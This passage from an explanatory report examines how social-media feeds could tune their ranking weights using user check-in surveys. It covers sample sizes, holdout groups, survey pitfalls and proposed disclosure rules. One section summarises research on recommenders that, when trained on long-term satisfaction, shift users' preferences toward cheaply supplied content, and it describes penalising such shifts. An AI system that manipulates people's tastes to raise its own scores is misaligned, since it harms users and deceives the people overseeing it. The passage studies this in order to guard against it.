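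| None | weight 1.60, answer 3.30 | weight 2.20, answer 3.30 |
| −0.4 | weight 1.99, answer 2.90 | weight 4.96, answer 1.72 |

In the first case, the loop works. In the second, the benefit term grows steadily stronger and the other goals lose influence without any gain. In the third, the loop makes people worse off and keeps making the same correction.

The second and third cases can easily happen if the prediction of benefit comes from correlations. People who see many posts about running may report better moods because runners tend to be healthier. Showing those posts to everyone else won't make them healthier, and might make a few feel guilty. The random groups in step 2 protect against this. If people with a weight of 0.9 average 3.26 and people with 1.1 average 3.34, the extra 0.2 of weight raised the average by 0.08, so adding 1 to the weight should raise it by about 0.4. A team that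 found a zero or negative effect would stop the updates and repair the prediction.

The holdout helps keep the team from correcting for changes the feed didn't cause. Suppose the average drops from 3.3 to 3.1 during a bitter election campaign. The rule would raise the weight by 0.2 instead of 0.1, even if the feed had nothing to do with the drop. If the holdout's average also fell by 0.2, the team would know to leave the weight alone. After a year, the holdout also shows whether the updates together did any good.

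### How many people it takes

For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from setting the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80%. For a difference of 0.03, about the size of the effect on polarisation in the 2024 election experiment, the formula gives about 17,400 people per group. Because d is squared, the required group size changes quickly with the size of the effect.

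| Difference (standard deviations) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 157,000 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 |

Outside researchers can rarely afford this. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, over 250,000 people started its screening survey, but only about 7,000 had become participants by then, at a cost of $60 to $65 each. At that price, two groups of 17,400 would cost over $2 million. A large platform doesn't have to recruit anyone, but if 2% of people answer, it still has to send the question to about 1.7 million people to fill both groups.

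These numbers are a problem for the worked update too. Answers on a five-point scale often have a standard deviation of around one point, so the gap of 0.2 points is about 0.2 standard deviations. That is four times the 0.05 that Cunningham and colleagues give as a rough ceiling for the effect of ranking changes on broad outcomes such as wellbeing. Suppose adding 1 to the weight raises the average answer by 0.04, a tenth of the effect in the table's first row. The weight would then have to reach 6 to meet the floor, and closing half the gap would take 34 monthly updates, nearly three years. The extra weight would probably stop helping long before that. If no ranking can reach the floor, the weight keeps rising until the benefit term outweighs everything else. The team should therefore cap the weight and set the floor at a level that an experiment has already reached.

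Small variations in the weights also become useless at this scale. With an effect of 0.04, groups at 0.9 and 1.1 would differ by only 0.008 points, which would take about 245,000 people per group to detect. Groups at 0 and 2 would differ by 0.08, which would take about 2,500 per group, though some people would get a noticeably odd feed. One platform at the workshop likewise advised experimenting with large ranking changes to move broad measures.

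### Why one person's answers can't set her own weights

One user's answers are too few to correct the weights in her own feed if the weights have only a small effect on those answers. Suppose a platform alternates her benefit weight between high and low from week to week and asks her one question a week. After a year it has 26 answers under each setting, and the standard error of the difference in means is √(2/26), or 0.28 standard deviations of her answers. If the true effect is 0.03 standard deviations, the standard error is nine times the effect, and the estimate would have the right sign 54% of the time. She would have to answer weekly for about 670 years to reach the usual 80% power.

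Applying the update rule directly to her answers, without the estimate, is no better. If she is exactly at the floor and answers 3 half the time and 4 the other half, each answer moves her weight up or down by 0.25. After twelve check-ins, the weight will typically be about 0.9 away from where it started, even though neither she nor the feed has changed.

Alternating weights also assumes that the effect of last week's feed has worn off, which may be wrong. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign on a platform had a lasting effect on people's feeds. If the high-weight weeks still affect the low-weight weeks, the comparison will understate the difference between the two weights.

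Some effects on individuals are much larger than 0.03. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of someone with an eating disorder, who could suffer badly from a feed full of diet videos that do most people no harm. But detecting even an effect of half a standard deviation in one person would take nearly two and a half years of weekly answers, so a button that immediately removes diet videos would serve her better.

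Check-ins are much more useful when the platform pools answers across people. It can still let the weights differ between people, but only as far as the data justify. Suppose the true effect of the benefit weight varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.05. After a year of weekly answers, the best estimate of the effect for one user would be based about 3% on her own results and 97% on the average for people like her. Her answers would therefore barely affect her own feed, but combined with everyone else's, they could improve the feed for all users.

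"People like her" can be a fairly narrow group. A small average effect may come from a large effect on a few people, and several platforms told the workshop that they often see big differences by country, age and how heavily people use the product. If an average effect of 0.03 comes entirely from one tenth of users, the effect on that tenth is 0.3, and a test among them needs about 174 people per group instead of 17,400. The team has to choose that tenth in advance, because searching through enough subgroups will turn up one that seems to respond. YouTube has worked on something similar, using behaviour instead of surveys, to try to reduce the "unhealthy" content watched by the 5% of users most exposed to it.

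Asking the same people more than once also reduces the number of people needed. Someone who is cheerful in January is usually fairly cheerful in March, and adjusting for the January answer removes that part of the variation. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.7, asking once before the change and once after cuts the number needed from 17,400 people per group to about 8,900. Asking once before and four times after cuts it to about 5,000. This assumes that the effect is the same in all four later surveys and that people keep answering.

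A team can also look for something that responds sooner or more strongly than the final outcome. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar delay in podcast recommendations, where the outcome is how much someone listens in the 60 days after a recommendation. The system predicts that outcome from the data it has so far and revises the prediction as more data arrives. The outcome there is engagement, but a platform could predict survey answers the same way.

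Session-level surveys, which ask people about their last visit when they next open the app, could fill this role. A platform at the workshop recommended them as a middle step between questions about single posts and questions about life in general. If a ranking change moves answers about the session by 0.15 standard deviations, 700 people per group are enough to detect it. The team would still need an occasional test on the full sample to check that improving the session answers also improves the monthly ones.

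### What check-ins have picked up so far

The evidence from inside companies is much better for questions about what happened to people than for questions about how they are. In a continuing survey on Facebook and Instagram, known as TRIPS, Meta asked people whether they had come across bullying, nudity, misinformation, impersonation and the like in the past seven days. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes often affect answers to such questions. Some of these effects are close to mechanical, since lowering the rank of posts that a nudity classifier flags should reduce reports of nudity. Bullying is harder to detect automatically because it depends on the people involved and their history, but platforms have changed answers about bullying too. In 2020 Instagram found that people who had received recent product changes reported bullying about as often as a holdout group, but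 those affected rated it as less severe.

Satisfaction is much harder to change. Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" was one of the largest ranking changes any platform has made, but its effects on satisfaction with the feed and on the feed's relevance were barely significant or not significant. The company also asked people whether they felt that Facebook "cares about you", and even big product changes usually made no significant difference to their answers. An internal document from 2020 called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions."

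Check-ins about wellbeing have an even weaker record. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, told Hendrix that companies have broadly not succeeded in ranking for questions like "how is your wellbeing today?", because the answers don't change. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge put short questions in participants' feeds during its election experiment and found null results on all of them.

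Iyer concludes that people should stop arguing about social media's overall effect on wellbeing and focus on harassment, misinformation and content quality, which ranking can demonstrably change. One platform at the workshop said that "a narrow scope works." For example, teenagers can get fewer unwanted messages from strangers even if nobody can show that this makes them happier on average.

That is good advice for choosing a check-in question, but specific experiences still need large samples when they are rare. If 5% of users report harassment and a change reduces this to 4%, a test needs about 6,700 people per group to detect it reliably. Narrow questions can also miss problems, since a feed might eliminate every listed experience and still leave people feeling they wasted the evening. Stray told Hendrix that the effects on wellbeing and polarisation are probably larger than platforms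 admit and perhaps smaller than regulators believe. If so, a company could use narrow questions to correct the weights, and survey a very large sample about wellbeing once or twice a year to catch any serious decline.

### Ways the answers can go wrong

Unhappy people may leave, which raises the average among those who remain. Suppose 700 users answer 4 and 300 answer 2, for an average of 3.4. If half of the unhappy users quit, the average rises to 3.65, above the floor, and the loop lowers the weight on benefit. The team can avoid this by counting everyone it originally assigned to each group, including those who left. It can survey some of them by email and use the last answer from the rest. In this example, using the last answers of all 150 who quit brings the average back to 3.4. The team should also compare how many people quit under each set of weights.

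Many more people stay but stop answering. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) reports very low engagement with the weekly surveys on POPROX, a research platform that sends people news recommendations and relies on unpaid volunteers, even though POPROX tries to keep its surveys short. A big platform can avoid fatigue by asking each person very rarely. With 10 million users and one question per person per year, it would ask about 27,000 people a day. If 2% answered, it would collect enough answers about every two months to detect a difference of 0.03. But this loses the advantage of asking the same people repeatedly, so it makes sense to add a small panel of people paid to answer regularly.

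The meaning of an answer can also change. A user whose feed improves may come to expect more and give it the same rating a year later, and one whose feed gets worse may get used to it. A holdout corrects for changes in standards that affect everyone, such as a growing dislike of social media, but not for changes that the new ranking causes. One established remedy is to ask users to rate a short description of somebody else's experience along with their own. If a user rates the same description 3 in January and 2 in June, and rates her own feed 3 both times, her standards have risen and her feed has probably improved. Answers about events, such as whether anyone insulted the user this week, depend less on standards than answers about satisfaction.

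Staff can choose a question because it gives the result they want, as former employees said of Facebook's "good for the world" survey, or because it performed best by chance. Safeguards include registering the question and analysis in advance, keeping the wording fixed throughout the test, and publishing the answers to every question asked. Letting people outside the product team choose the question would also help, since the team's bonuses may depend on the answer.

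The hardest objection is that a system could improve users' answers at check-ins by changing what they want. Suppose a user rates careful local reporting 5 and celebrity clips 2. Good reporting is scarce, so her feed has three reports and seven clips, and the average rating is 2.9. After months of clips her tastes change, and she now rates clips 4 and reports 3. Clips are plentiful, so the feed can show her ten of them, which raises the average to 4.0, although the same feed would score 2.0 by her original ratings.

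Carroll, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that a recommender trained to maximise satisfaction over a long period has an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. They propose estimating how a system would shift preferences before it is released. The designers train a model on records of past behaviour to predict how people's tastes would change under the new recommender. They then compare the predicted shifts with a range they consider safe, such as the way tastes would drift without the recommender's influence, and penalise the system for moving people outside that range. In simulations, this avoided the manipulative behaviour while the system still produced engagement.

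The simple loop above doesn't plan ahead as those systems do, so it can't aim to change anyone's tastes. But if some weights shift people's tastes towards whatever the platform can supply cheaply, their check-in answers will improve and the loop will still move towards those weights. The check-in can't distinguish this change in tastes from an improvement in the feed.

As a partial safeguard, the team could ask people what they want from the feed when they join, ask again later, and compare the change with the change in the holdout. The user with the clips would stand out if people on the new weights had lost interest in local news and people in the holdout hadn't. The team could also show people their earlier answers and ask whether they are glad of the change. Neither check is conclusive. The holdout has a recommender too, which also affects its members' tastes, and a person whose preferences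 have shifted may well endorse the shift. Some shifts are also good, as when people learn to love jazz because somebody kept playing it to them. The designers, or somebody supervising them, have to decide which shifts count as good.

### Proposed rules for long-term tests

Most of these safeguards require a company to keep checking a product after launch and to tell outsiders what it finds. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, March 2025), written by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes making both compulsory. Platforms would have to run holdout experiments continuously, each lasting at least 12 months, and publish the combined results without identifying anyone. An independent third party would audit the experiments. Platforms would also have to disclose their weights, their long-term measures and the metrics they use to evaluate the teams that design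 the ranking.

If a company says it measures long-term value with a quarterly survey but rewards its ranking team for daily use, the team will probably choose weights that increase daily use. Publishing both measures would reveal the mismatch.

Twelve months might still be too short to catch a reversal as slow as the one in Facebook's test with fewer quality terms. A holdout also shows only what the platform measures. A platform could meet the 12-month requirement by recording only usage, without asking users anything, although disclosing its long-term measures would at least let outsiders notice.

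The group proposes stricter rules for children. Children's default feed would have to aim at long-term value, and a platform that didn't know enough about what that meant for children would have to use an unpersonalised feed. For countries outside the United States, the group also says platforms should measure and disclose the total harm to at-risk groups. This would help because averages can hide harm to a small group: an effect of 0.3 standard deviations on a tenth of users can look like an effect of 0.03 on everyone. Not every member of the group agrees with every detail.

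No law appears to have adopted the 12-month holdout requirement. American states considered more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024 and passed more than a dozen, many of which then faced court challenges. Many attempts at regulation have aimed to restrict algorithms or personalisation rather than require evidence about their effects. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which is older than the proposals, comes closer. It requires the largest platforms to assess certain risks every year and undergo independent audits, but it doesn't require them to keep a holdout or ask users anything. X voluntarily met part of the group's first demand when it published its weights in August 2026, but it didn't include any long-term results.
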